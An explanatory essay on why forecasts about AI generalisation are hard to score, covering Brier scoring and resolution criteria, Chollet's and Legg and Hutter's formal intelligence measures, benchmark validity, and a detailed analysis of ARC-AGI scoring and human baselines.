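# Why It Is Hard to Define Measures of AI Generalisation That Forecasts Can Be Scored On

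## Scored forecasts and the meaning of generalisation

Generalisation in AI is success on cases that differ from those in a system's training. A program trained only on sums generalises slightly if it correctly adds two numbers that were not in its training data, and a great deal if it plays passable chess from a page of rules. Forecasters would like to predict how far this ability will extend in future systems and how quickly those systems will learn new tasks, because both bear on which kinds of work AI could take over and how much warning people would get. Such predictions are useful mainly if people can later check whether they came true. That is harder for generalisation than for election results or oil prices, partly because of how scoring works and partly because of what "generalisation" means.

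### How a forecast earns a score

Many everyday predictions can't be scored. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) points out that "might happen" can mean a probability as low as 0.1 or as high as 0.9, depending on context. A pundit whose prediction seems to have failed can also claim that the event almost happened or that it will still happen. Forecasting tournaments avoid both problems by collecting numerical probabilities from many people on the same written questions.

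A scored forecast has five parts: a question, resolution criteria (the written rules for deciding the answer), a resolver (the person or panel who applies those rules), an outcome and a score. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) analyses two years of a forecasting tournament that the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a US intelligence research agency, began in 2011. One of the 199 questions was whether China would have a significant outbreak of H5N1 bird flu in 2012, with "significant" defined as at least 20 infected people and five casualties. Forecasters could enter a probability from 21 February and revise it until the question closed, on 30 December at the latest. The resolver then only had to compare two counts with two thresholds and record the outcome as 1 if the outbreak had occurred and 0 if it had not.

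The usual score for a yes/no question is the Brier score. If p is the probability that the forecaster gave and o is the outcome, the score is

(p − o)²

and lower is better. A forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. A forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25 either way. One score is weak evidence of skill, because an event with a true probability of 0.8 still fails to occur one time in five, so analysts average over many questions. *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, a study of how well people foresee which research claims will replicate, uses this average, which runs from 0 to 1. Mellers and colleagues add the squared errors for "yes" and for "no", which doubles the figure: a forecast of 0.75 on an event that happens scores 0.125 on their scale and 0.0625 on the other. Their 743 forecasters averaged 0.30 on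 the doubled scale, where spreading probability evenly over the possible answers would have scored 0.53.

Statisticians call the Brier score a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe. The algebra is short. Suppose someone believes that an event has probability q and reports p. The expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

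The forecaster cannot change q(1 − q), and (p − q)² is zero only when the reported probability p equals the believed probability q. Someone who believes 0.7 therefore expects a score of 0.21 from reporting 0.7, 0.25 from reporting 0.9 and 0.30 from reporting 1. If the score were instead the plain distance between p and the outcome o, the same person would expect 0.42 from reporting 0.7 and 0.30 from reporting 1, so they would expect a better (lower) score from claiming certainty than from reporting their actual belief.

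An honest forecaster can still have a poor average score. *Edge Master Class 2015*, a talk by the psychologist whose Good Judgment Project won the IARPA tournament, distinguishes calibration from discrimination (Tetlock, 2015). Forecasters are calibrated if the things they rate at 60 per cent happen 60 per cent of the time. They discriminate if they give much higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. Someone who answers only 0.6 or 0.4, and whose events happen at exactly those rates, is perfectly calibrated but gets a mean Brier score of 0.24, barely better than the 0.25 of someone who answers 0.5 to everything.

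All of this takes o as given. If a resolver's ruling can differ from the facts, the report with the best expected score also differs from the forecaster's honest belief about the facts. A forecaster might be 90 per cent sure that an event will happen, and think the resolver has a one in five chance of ruling the wrong way whether or not it does. The best report is then the probability of a "yes" ruling, which is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. The scoring rule still works, but it elicits a forecast of the resolver's behaviour. Gil (2021), in *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, lists this among the drawbacks of an ambiguous question, and adds that forecasters interested in the subject itself may find it dull to guess how an arbiter will rule. The damage is worst for confident forecasts, since a report of 0.95 scores 0.0025 on a "yes" ruling and 0.9025 on a "no" ruling. Some other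 proper rules are harsher still, and Tetlock compares their penalty for a failed forecast of 1 to capital punishment.

A platform can instead void a disputed question, resolving it neither way. Forecasters then usually earn nothing for their work, according to Gil. Voiding could also skew the record. If questions are voided mostly when something strange happens, the forecasters who predicted it get no credit.

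### The clairvoyance test

Tetlock's clairvoyance test checks whether a question can have an undisputed outcome. A question passes if someone who sees the future perfectly could answer it at once, without first asking what the words mean. Another of the IARPA questions, whether Bashar al-Assad would remain President of Syria through 31 January 2012, passes easily. *‘Operationalizable’ questions*, a guide for people who propose research questions, includes an AI example that has trouble passing, which is whether an AI will exhibit a goal that its human creators did not supply. A clairvoyant could watch every computation in the system and still not know what to answer, because nobody has settled how to tell one AI goal from another. "Will AI systems generalise well by 2030?" fails for a similar reason.

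A question must pass the clairvoyance test before forecasts on it can be scored, but passing is not enough, because a human resolver sees only public information and may have only an afternoon to spend on it. One example is the question of whether a certain model solved a problem that had no counterpart anywhere in its training data. Once someone defines "counterpart", a clairvoyant could answer this question, but a human resolver could not if the developer keeps the data private.

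Tetlock also describes a trade-off between rigour and relevance. Policymakers care about the stability of the eurozone, but a tournament needs specific questions on matters like Spanish bond yields, each of which bears only slightly on the larger issue. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, face the same trade-off in forecasting threats to humanity's survival, where the most obviously relevant questions may take decades to resolve. Generalisation poses a further problem, because people can disagree about what happened even after the forecast period ends.

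### What counts as generalising

Researchers use "generalisation" to mean the process of forming a general rule from examples, the resulting rule, or the application of that rule to new cases (Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues, *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines*, 2024). Forecasters mostly need the application, because it produces right and wrong answers that they can count. But new cases can differ a little or a lot from the examples. Suppose developers train a system to read handwritten postcodes on envelopes from one American sorting office.

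Tomorrow's envelopes from the same office are new items from the training distribution, the pattern of cases from which the training examples came. Theory is strongest for this kind of generalisation. The "probably approximately correct" framework, for example, gives conditions under which a rule learnt from a random sample will usually make few errors on fresh data from the same distribution. Measurement is also easy, because the developers can hold back some envelopes during training and count the mistakes on them afterwards.

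Envelopes from Germany, where many people put a bar through the seven, come from a different distribution, although the task is the same. Ilievski and colleagues note that the formal theories barely cover this kind of shift and offer no guarantees in the general case. Researchers can estimate the size of a shift with statistical distances between the training and test data, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence or the Wasserstein distance. For language models, a common proxy is perplexity, which is higher for text to which the model assigns a lower probability. The distances depend on which features the researcher compares, since two piles of envelopes can have similar ink colours but very different digit shapes. Calculating these distances also requires access to the training data.

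Adding up a handwritten column of figures, or reading a sheet of music, would be a new kind of task for the postcode reader. Ilievski and colleagues distinguish extension, when a learner applies an existing scheme to further situations, from analogy, when it adapts the scheme to a new context, and they find the mathematics less well established for both. There is no agreed measure of the distance between tasks, so sensible people can disagree about whether adding up the column is a new kind of task or the old one with a step added.

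A forecaster who asks how well systems generalise "overall" still has to choose a range of cases, because the comparison depends on it. According to the no-free-lunch theorem, all statistical learners generalise equally well when averaged over every possible distribution, with no prior knowledge. For each world in which a method's guesses about unseen cases are right, there is another in which the same guesses are wrong. Real systems can still differ in practice, because the theorem's average includes a vast number of worlds that look nothing like this one.

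Evaluators also cannot tell from a correct answer alone whether the system recalled it from training. Ilievski and colleagues observe that users want recall when they ask for the capital of France, while recognising an unfamiliar vase requires generalisation. An evaluator has to decide beforehand which of these a task should test. François Chollet, an AI researcher, addresses this problem with a formal measure that discounts skill a system owes to prior knowledge and practice.

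Questions about the speed of learning need separate terms. Metalearning is learning that reduces the experience needed to learn later tasks. For example, someone who has learnt Spanish and Italian will usually need fewer lessons to reach a given level in Portuguese. In-context learning is picking up a task from examples or instructions in the prompt, which is the text a user gives a model. It doesn't change the model's weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts, so the model can lose the ability when the prompt is removed. The two can overlap, because training on many varied tasks may make a model better at learning from prompts. A forecast about generalisation can be scored on a single success rate, but one about metalearning has to compare how much experience a system needs for a new task with how much it would have needed without the earlier learning.

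Any of these forecasts is easiest to base on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare systems. A benchmark provides a dated number from an identifiable source. But its tasks may be new items of a familiar kind, items from a shifted distribution, or tasks of a new kind, and the overall percentage does not distinguish between them.

### What "explicit" and "human-checkable" require

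Explicit criteria are written down before anyone forecasts, in enough detail to settle cases their author did not expect. Gil quotes the forecasting platform Metaculus's advice to define terms with near-pedantic care, choose a source that will still be available at resolution, and plan for the case where it is not. This is laborious in AI because many of its terms lack a settled definition. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, reports that his collaborator Misha Yagudin knows of at least five working definitions of "human-level AGI" (artificial general intelligence). Even engineering quantities can be ambiguous. The number of arithmetic operations a dollar buys depends on whether the chip works with 64-bit or 8-bit numbers, and on whether a multiplication and an addition carried out together count as one operation or two.

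People can check an outcome only if the evidence is public, or at least open to the resolver, and the check doesn't take too much time or money. The time and money required affect what forecasters end up predicting. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) note that earlier attempts to produce and resolve questions automatically relied on recurring data such as weather and stock prices, which limited the variety and usefulness of the questions. Their own system uses language models for both tasks. That could make checking much faster and cheaper, though a person must still be able to retrace a verdict if someone contests it. Benchmark leaderboards are the closest equivalent to weather records for AI capabilities, and question writers have the same reason to rely on them.

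Two competent resolvers should also reach the same verdict independently when given the same criteria and evidence. A question writer can test this beforehand by giving both of them invented results. The resolvers would probably agree on the postcode reader's error rate on held-back envelopes, but probably not on whether it had "coped with a new kind of task", because they would first have to agree on what was new.

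Forecasters most want to ask about cases that nobody has seen yet, but a question can be scored only if it describes its cases in advance, precisely enough for different people to agree on the result. Each detail that makes agreement more likely also narrows the question and gives developers a specific target to prepare for. A forecast can therefore be indisputably correct and still reveal little about how the system would handle the next unfamiliar task.

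## Why a test score alone does not measure generalisation

A test score counts right answers, but the amount of generalisation needed to produce them depends on what the system had before the test, including its training data and anything its developers built in. Two systems can therefore get the same score with very different amounts of generalisation, and marking their answers more carefully won't reveal the difference.

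Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have learnt the game, and we can take their strength as a sign that they could learn other things too. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that this inference fails for machines, because developers can raise a system's skill at a known task without making it any better at new ones.

### Two ways to buy a score

A system can score well on a test because its developers built the solution into it. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, used search methods and chess knowledge that its engineers had supplied, and it could only play chess.

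Developers can also raise a test score by adding training data. Chollet imagines a lookup table that pairs each situation in its training data with a suitable response, and handles a new situation by copying the response to the most similar stored one. The table generalises a little, and how much depends only on its rule for judging similarity. With unlimited data it could still master any video game. Its score would climb as developers added entries, while its ability to generalise stayed the same. A real case is OpenAI Five, which trained on 45,000 years of play at the team video game Dota 2 and beat top human players. It could handle only 16 of the game's 100-odd characters, and within days of OpenAI letting the public play against it, players well below champion level had found reliable ways to win.

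Built-in knowledge makes it harder to say what counts as a new case. In system-centric generalisation, a situation only has to be new to the system. In what Chollet calls developer-aware generalisation, it has to be new to the developers as well. Suppose an engineer studies a type of IQ puzzle, works out how to solve it and writes the method into a program. Every puzzle is new to the program, so it generalises perfectly in the system-centric sense, even though the engineer worked out the method. A researcher named Evans did something like this in the 1960s when he wrote ANALOGY, a program that could solve geometric puzzles of the kind found in intelligence tests.

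Testing a system on many tasks doesn't solve the problem if the developers know the tasks in advance, because they can prepare for each one. Keeping the tasks secret helps more. But to confirm that a task was new to the developers as well as the system, whoever resolves the forecast would still have to find out what the developers knew, and no public record covers that.

### A measure that accounts for preparation

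Chollet proposes measuring how efficiently a system acquires skill, given what it started with, what it experienced in training and how far the test departs from that training. In his formal set-up, the learner, which he calls the intelligent system, trains on a task and outputs a "skill program", a frozen solver that is then evaluated on its own. He calls the sequence of situations, responses and feedback during training the curriculum.

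The mathematics uses algorithmic complexity, written H(s), which is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the string s. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, while a long random string has high complexity. H(a | b) is the length of the shortest program that produces a when given b as input. Since programs are strings, H can also measure how much of one program is already present in another.

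Sol is the shortest program that reaches a required level of skill on the task, and IS₀ is the learner before training. The measure combines three quantities of information, each divided by H(Sol).

Generalisation difficulty is

GD = H(Sol | TrainSol, IS₀) / H(Sol),

where TrainSol is the shortest program that performs optimally on the training situations. GD is the share of the solution that someone would still have to write if they already had TrainSol and the untrained learner. (The paper's prose describes it as the share "explained" by these two, but the formula gives the share left unexplained.) Including IS₀ makes the quantity developer-aware, because IS₀ contains whatever the developers built in.

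The simplest program that fits the training data can be a poor guide to new cases. Chollet gives an example with points on a line. The point at −0.75 is labelled "false" and the point at 0.15 is labelled "true", so the rule "true if above zero" fits both. But the rule fails on a third point, at −0.1, whose label is "true". A longer program that stored both points and copied the label of the nearer one would have been right.

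Priors are the share of the solution that the learner contains at the start:

P = [H(Sol) − H(Sol | IS₀)] / H(Sol).

Knowledge that is irrelevant to the task adds almost nothing to P, however much of it there is.

Experience adds up what the learner could have gained at each step of training:

E = Σ [H(Sol | ISₜ) − H(Sol | ISₜ, dataₜ)] / H(Sol),

where ISₜ is the learner at step t and dataₜ is what it receives at that step. Only information that is relevant to the solution and new to the learner counts. If a fast learner gets everything it needs from the first ten steps of a curriculum, the next ninety add nothing to its E. A slow learner that needs all hundred steps is charged for all of them.

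The full measure is then

I(IS, scope) = Avg { ω(T) · θ(T) · Σ Pr(C) · GD / (P + E) }.

In this formula, IS is the learner and scope is the set of tasks being considered. Avg is the average over every task T in that set. θ(T) is the level of skill that counts as solving T, and ω(T) is the value the evaluator places on reaching it. C is a curriculum and Pr(C) is the probability that the learner goes through it. The sum covers only curricula that bring the learner up to θ(T), so curricula that leave it below that level add nothing to its score. GD, P and E are the three quantities above, calculated for that learner and task at that level of skill. GD and E also depend on the curriculum. A second version of the formula replaces θ(T) with the highest skill the learner can reach.

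### Two systems that both score 80 per cent

Suppose systems A and B both score 80 per cent on a test, A after training on ten similar tasks and B after training on ten million. The figures for P, E and GD below are invented because nobody can measure the real ones.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Similar tasks in training | 10 | 10,000,000 |
| Test score | 80% | 80% |
| Priors, P | 0.2 | 0.2 |
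| Experience, E | 0.8 | 5.8 |
| Generalisation difficulty, GD | 0.6 | 0.06 |
| GD / (P + E) | 0.6 | 0.01 |

If solving the task means scoring 80 per cent, the evaluator assigns that score a value of 1, and both systems always reach it, then the measure is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 for A and 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008 for B, so A's result is 60 times B's.

B trained on a million times as many tasks, but its experience is only about seven times A's, because it learnt nothing new from most of the ten million tasks. B's figure exceeds 1 because it needed to see the same information repeatedly before absorbing it. A and B differ more in generalisation difficulty. A crude program can fit ten tasks and still be far from the solution, whereas any program that handles ten million similar tasks probably contains most of it. Under the formula as written, the long curriculum would lower B's result even if B had learnt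 everything it needed from the first ten tasks.

A leaderboard would show none of this. A question about which system will score higher resolves as a tie, and a forecaster who correctly judged that A was the better generaliser gets no credit. Publishing the number of training tasks would help a reader guess which system had generalised more, but it would not determine E, which depends on how much of each task was new to the system at the time.

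### Testing on everything at once

An older proposal deals with preparation by making the test very broad. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) condensed some 70 informal definitions of intelligence into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", then formalised it. An agent takes actions, and an environment responds with observations and rewards. In one of their examples, someone repeatedly tosses two coins, and the agent wins money each time it correctly guesses the number of heads. If the coins are fair, it should always guess one. If they are heavily biased, a good agent will eventually notice and change its guess.

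The measure is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ).

Υ(π) is the universal intelligence of the agent π. The sum covers every environment μ that a computer could simulate and whose rewards can't total more than 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ. K(μ), usually called Kolmogorov complexity, is the same idea as H above. It is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ on a chosen "reference machine", an idealised general-purpose computer. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe counts for 1,024 times as much as one that takes 20.

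Deep Blue scores very low on this measure because chess, whose rules take many bits to describe, has little weight, and Deep Blue is useless in nearly every other environment. Legg and Hutter rank it below a simple agent that keeps a table of which action has brought the best reward after each observation and usually repeats that action.

Unlike Chollet's formula, this test does not penalise an agent for built-in knowledge, however much it has. Preparing for a few environments still barely raises the agent's score, because the score is a sum over all environments. A slow learner also scores lower, because it misses rewards while it works out what to do.

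### Why nobody can calculate either measure

Kolmogorov complexity is not computable. The length of any program that prints a given string is an upper limit on the string's complexity. Showing that no shorter program prints the string would require ruling out every shorter program, including those still running, and no general method can determine which of them will ever stop.

Chollet's measure is a ratio of quantities for which we can find only upper limits. This is a serious problem because upper limits on the parts put no useful limit on the ratio. The measure also refers to the shortest program that would pass the test, and nobody has any idea what that program looks like for a task such as translating novels. Chollet himself says it is generally impractical to quantify prior knowledge in full. Legg and Hutter's measure has the further problem of being a sum of infinitely many terms.

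Both measures also depend on the choice of reference machine. Switching machines changes every complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, which theorists can often ignore. But a difference of 20 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of about a million, which can reverse the ranking of two agents. Legg and Hutter acknowledge this but expect the effect to be minor for capable agents if the machine is simple, though they had no elegant way to choose such a machine.

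They also deny that a definition of intelligence has to be practical, and draw an analogy with randomness. A perfectly random sequence has no pattern at all. Nobody can verify that, so statisticians test for particular patterns instead. If passing those tests were the definition of randomness, someone could construct a highly regular sequence that passed them all, and it would count as random. They argue that it is better to keep the ideal definition and accept that the tests are imperfect. That is reasonable for a definition, but someone resolving a forecast has only the tests to use.

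Legg and Hutter suggest making their universal intelligence measure computable by replacing Kolmogorov complexity with a version that also counts a program's running time, and testing agents on a random sample of environments. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) develops such a test, on the grounds that the original measure is unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly. A forecasting question could use a test like this if it fixed the reference machine, the sampling method and the time limits in advance, and forecasters would then be predicting performance on that particular sample.

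### No neutral choice of tasks

Even an evaluator who could calculate every complexity would still have to choose the tasks and their weights. Suppose one system scores 90 per cent on programming and 50 on translation, while another scores 60 and 75. With equal weights, the first system leads by 70 to 67.5. If translation counts double, the second leads by 70 to about 63.

If a measure weights every possible task equally, all learners get the same score, by the no-free-lunch theorem. Suppose a learner has studied some labelled examples and must now answer yes or no on three new items. There are eight possible combinations of true answers, and any guess about one item is right in exactly four of them. Averaged over all eight, every learner therefore gets 50 per cent, whatever its method. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) credits the general result for yes/no classification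 to Wolpert in 1996.

Such results give every task equal weight, and almost all of those tasks have answers that follow no pattern. Of all long strings of yes/no answers, fewer than two in a million have a description at least 20 bits shorter than the string itself. The results therefore do not prove that no general-purpose learner can exist, though people sometimes cite them as proof. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) proves that some learners do better than others on average when simpler problems, as measured by Kolmogorov complexity, get more weight.

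Weighting by simplicity is still a choice. It is appealing because it favours no class of structured problems over another, but a forecaster who wants to know which jobs AI could take over has good reason to favour the tasks that employers pay for. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) points out that the universal formula still defines a measure when restricted to a smaller set of environments, and that the weights can change too.

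Chollet restricts the scope to tasks that matter to people and rejects a single absolute scale. He argues that human intelligence is specialised. For example, people are nearly optimal at finding the shortest route through a small number of points, but they do worse than one of the simplest rules at finding the longest. Legg and Hutter wanted to avoid this kind of human-centred standard. An experiment is unlikely to settle the disagreement because it is about which tasks matter, so a question writer has to choose between the two positions by listing the tasks and their weights.

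### What a proxy has to show

One reply is that forecasters don't need an exact definition. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, doubts that more effort would produce a universal definition of intelligence, and treats the formal accounts as idealisations to study. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) still compares several candidates, including Legg and Hutter's. If the concept stays unsettled, forecasters could use a proxy, a checkable quantity that stands in for it.

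Saxon, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarks as Microscopes*, would stop testing for generality altogether. They discuss an Air Canada chatbot that promised a customer a bereavement discount contrary to the airline's policy, after which a Canadian court held the airline liable. They doubt that general benchmark results could have predicted this failure. A test built from the airline's own rules might have caught it, and its results would be easy to check. Such a test is useful to an airline, but it doesn't measure the generalisation a forecaster needs to measure, because it reveals little about tasks nobody has thought to test.

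A test used as a proxy for generalisation needs construct validity, which is evidence that it measures the ability it is said to measure. Saxon and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with an exam on which a diligent scholar and a printed answer key both score 100 per cent. To support a claim about ability, the test's designers would have to show that nothing without the ability could score well, which Saxon and colleagues concede may be impossible to prove.

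*BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) sets a lower standard that benchmark designers can meet. It assesses 24 AI benchmarks against 46 criteria, which include defining the ability being tested, explaining how that ability translates into the test's tasks, and reporting how well humans and random guessing do. The designers of most of the benchmarks did not report statistical significance or make their results easy to replicate, so someone resolving a forecast might not know whether a two-point lead was real. A system that had memorised the answers could still score well on a benchmark that met all 46 criteria.

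Stronger evidence would come from showing that success on the test predicts success on a range of real-world tasks. Chollet wants benchmark designers to measure this relationship statistically, as psychologists do for intelligence tests, but he admits that ARC, the puzzle benchmark he published alongside his measure, did not yet have such evidence. Psychologists' results for people can't simply be applied to machines because, as Legg and Hutter observe, IQ tests rest on the assumption that the test-taker is more than a collection of algorithms for answering IQ questions. Results from earlier AI systems may not apply to later ones either, if developers begin training for a test they used to ignore.

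Anyone who forecasts generalisation through a proxy is therefore predicting both that the score will reach a certain level and that it will still track performance on unfamiliar tasks when it does. Forecasting questions usually cover only the first prediction. To cover the second, forecasters could also predict how closely the proxy's ranking of systems will match their ranking on tasks written after the forecasts close, although somebody would have to pay for those tasks.

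Chollet advises holding most of the terms in his formula fixed instead of trying to calculate them. Evaluators would compare only systems that can learn the same tasks and start with similar priors, set one skill level for all of them to reach, and see which reaches it with the least experience.

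## Measuring how fast a system learns something new

Comparing how fast two systems learn requires a unit of experience. Researchers have used examples, hours of practice, actions and repeated attempts, and the choice of unit can change which system counts as the faster learner.

### Examples and hours

One method is to plot a system's score on a new task against the number of examples it has seen. In the 2010s researchers often did this with Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, by testing whether a system could recognise an unfamiliar character after one or five examples. With a language model, the examples usually go in the prompt, so the curve measures in-context learning.

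Suppose model A scores 70 per cent on a new kind of puzzle with no examples and 80 per cent with eight, while model B goes from 20 to 75. Model A has the higher final score but B gains more, so which model ranks higher depends on which measure the forecast question uses. Comparing gains is a little unfair to A, which could gain at most 30 points. These scores also don't show what each model knew beforehand or how much computation it used on each example. A resolver can check the result if the question specifies the examples, their order and the number of runs, and if the model is still available.

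Researchers can instead count the practice a system needs to reach a set level, as in a Metaculus question about the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. This measure leaves out any improvement beyond that level and gives no score to a system that never reaches it. "Hours of practice" also needs a definition, because a developer can run 100 copies of a system for half an hour each and get 50 hours of play in 30 minutes. To check the total, a resolver needs either the developer's training logs or a chance to supervise the practice.

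### Whether pretraining counts as practice

Pretraining is the long first stage of training, before a system is trained or tested on the task being measured. Suppose system A pretrains on many other games for 10,000 hours of play and then learns a new game in 2 hours, while system B starts from nothing and learns the same game in 50 hours. A is 25 times as fast as B if pretraining is treated as part of the learner. If it is counted as practice instead, A needed 10,002 hours, and B is about 200 times as fast.

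An evaluator could also divide A's pretraining time among all the games it goes on to learn. For n new games, A uses 10,000 + 2n hours in total and B uses 50n, so A uses fewer hours than B if there are at least 209 games.

The right choice depends on what the forecaster wants to know. Someone asking how soon a released model could learn a new job needs the 2-hour figure, because the pretraining is already done. Someone asking whether training methods are becoming more efficient should include the pretraining. Chollet's formula would make the choice largely unnecessary, because it adds priors to experience and so counts A's relevant knowledge either way, but nobody can calculate it.

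The figures of 2 hours and 50 measure metalearning only if B is the same system as A without the pretraining. If an untrained copy of A would have needed 40 hours, pretraining saved 38. Developers can't usefully run this comparison on a large language model, because an untrained copy couldn't follow the prompt. Comparisons with people have a similar problem. An adult who learns a new game in 20 minutes has decades of experience with objects, screens and other games, and evaluators count none of it.

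### The first two ARC benchmarks

Chollet designed the ARC benchmark, now in its third version, to reduce the accounting problem by using tasks that need very little prior knowledge. They draw on what psychologists call core knowledge, such as basic geometry and the idea that objects persist. In ARC-AGI-1, released in 2019, each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the system must apply that rule to a new grid.

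ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with the same format but harder rules, many of which involve several steps. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that people take about 30 seconds on average to solve a task from the first version and about 300 seconds for one from the second. The foundation, which Chollet co-founded, used more than 400 untrained people to check that humans could solve every ARC-AGI-2 task.

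Both versions test a single point on the learning curve. A system gets credit for solving a task from the examples provided, but no extra credit for needing fewer.

Scores on ARC-AGI-1 rose slowly for most of five years. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20 per cent of the hidden tasks by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024 the best competition score was 53.5 per cent, from systems that continued training during the test. In tests by ARC Prize that December, a preview of OpenAI's o3 model scored 76 per cent with limited computation and 88 per cent with the limits lifted, so its score depended partly on the amount spent on computation.

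ARC-AGI-2 scores rose much faster. The winners of the 2025 competition reached 24 per cent with a small model, and in February 2026, eleven months after the benchmark's release, Google reported 77.1 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It is hard to tell how much of this rise came from better learning, because the competition winners had trained their model on artificial practice tasks, and the foundation believes that commercial models have also trained on ARC-like data.

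### Counting actions in ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small video games. A player sees a 64-by-64 grid in up to 16 colours, and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. Each game has several levels, starting with an easy one, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

To test people, the foundation paid members of the public $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session in San Francisco, plus $5 for each game they completed. About ten people tried each game, once each, and a game qualified if at least two of them finished every level. The foundation therefore claims that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games. But ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 plays of the 25 public games, of which only 145, or 42 per cent, ended in a complete solution. Completion ranged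 from all ten players on one game to two of 14 on another.

These plays also provide the human baseline. For each level, ARC Prize ranks everyone who completed it by how many actions they took and uses the "upper median", which is third place out of four or five. Only moves that affect the game count as actions, so an AI system can reason for any length of time between moves without lowering its score.

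The paper gives the score for a completed level as

S = min(1.15, h/a)²,

where h is the human baseline and a is the number of actions the AI system took. A level it doesn't complete scores zero. For a game with n levels, of which the system completes the first k, the score is

E = min { (1 + 2 + … + k) / (1 + 2 + … + n), (1·S₁ + 2·S₂ + … + n·Sₙ) / (1 + 2 + … + n) }.

The benchmark score is the average of E over all the games. Later levels carry more weight, and the first term stops a system from making up for unfinished levels by playing the others very efficiently.

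As printed, the formula applies the cap before squaring, which would allow S to reach 1.32, but the paper's text and ARC Prize's scoring rules both set the maximum at 1.15. A system that earns the maximum on the first four levels of a five-level game can take more actions than the baseline on the last level and still get full marks for the game. It can take about 20 per cent more if the maximum is 1.15 and about 68 per cent more if it is 1.32. A forecasting question should therefore state which maximum it uses.

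Squaring also sharply lowers the scores of slow systems. A system that finishes all five levels with twice the human number of actions scores 25 per cent. One that matches the baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 40 per cent, so a system that never finishes a game can score higher than one that finishes every game.

To save money, the foundation stops a run once a system has used five times the human number of actions on a level. The paper calls the effect on scores negligible, because a slower solution would have earned less than 4 per cent for that level. But the system can't skip ahead, so it also loses the chance to score on every later level, including any it might have played well.

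When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 per cent. Its successor, Opus 5, had reached 30.2 per cent by July, according to The Decoder. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7 or 99.9 per cent in September, depending on the harness.

### What else affects an ARC-AGI-3 score

*ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's report on that year's competition, equates action efficiency with learning efficiency. But players use actions to carry out a plan as well as to discover the rules. Suppose a level takes 40 moves for someone who already knows it, and the human baseline is 50, which includes 10 moves of exploration. A system that explores for 20 moves and then plays perfectly takes 60, and scores (50/60)² = 69 per cent. The system explored twice as much as the human, but the difference looks much smaller in the score.

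The foundation tries to keep prior knowledge out by making the private games unlike the public ones and by testing whether its games are too similar. A pair of games fails the test if one program that solves both is at most half as long as the two separate solutions combined. When the separate solutions are equally long, the pair fails only if solving the second game takes no extra code, so two games could have a lot in common and still pass. Neither step compares the games with a model's training data.

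The paper also argues that preparation for known games doesn't carry over to new ones. Researchers built harnesses around three public games, and the foundation then tried them on the others. With one harness, Opus 4.6's score rose from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of the game TR87 but stayed at 0 on another game, BP35. Neither game is among the three the paper lists, so the TR87 result suggests that preparation can sometimes carry over.

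People see an ARC-AGI-3 grid as a picture, while a language model usually receives it as a long list of colour codes. Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues (2026), in *DiG-bench*, argue that this makes ARC-AGI-3 partly a test of perception. When they rewrote five of its games as text, Gemini 3.1 Pro beat all five in about as many steps as people took, though the rewriting may have made the games easier in other ways. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) also identifies perception as a problem. It reports a system that cleared 143 of the 183 public levels, typically with 23 per cent fewer actions than the human baseline. However, the public games are the easier ones, and the action comparison covers only the levels the system cleared.

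The foundation replies that perception can't be the main obstacle, because models solve some games through the same interface once they have the right harness. This is only partly convincing, because the harness in its example lets the model run its own code on past frames, and that code may have handled some of the perception.

A harness can also prevent a system from using what it has learnt. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI complains that the official harness discarded its model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves as the history grew. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history instead, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI has an interest in the higher figure, but The Decoder reports that Chollet accepted that general-purpose settings available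 to every customer are fair. The lower score was probably due more to forgetting than to slow learning.

The human baseline has problems too. momom2, a forum commenter, objects that the baseline for a level leaves out everyone who failed it. If only two people finished a game, the baseline for its last level is the slower of the two. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48 per cent, and momom2's rougher estimate is 40 to 80 per cent. A forecast of when AI will reach 100 per cent is therefore a forecast of when it will score well above the average tester.

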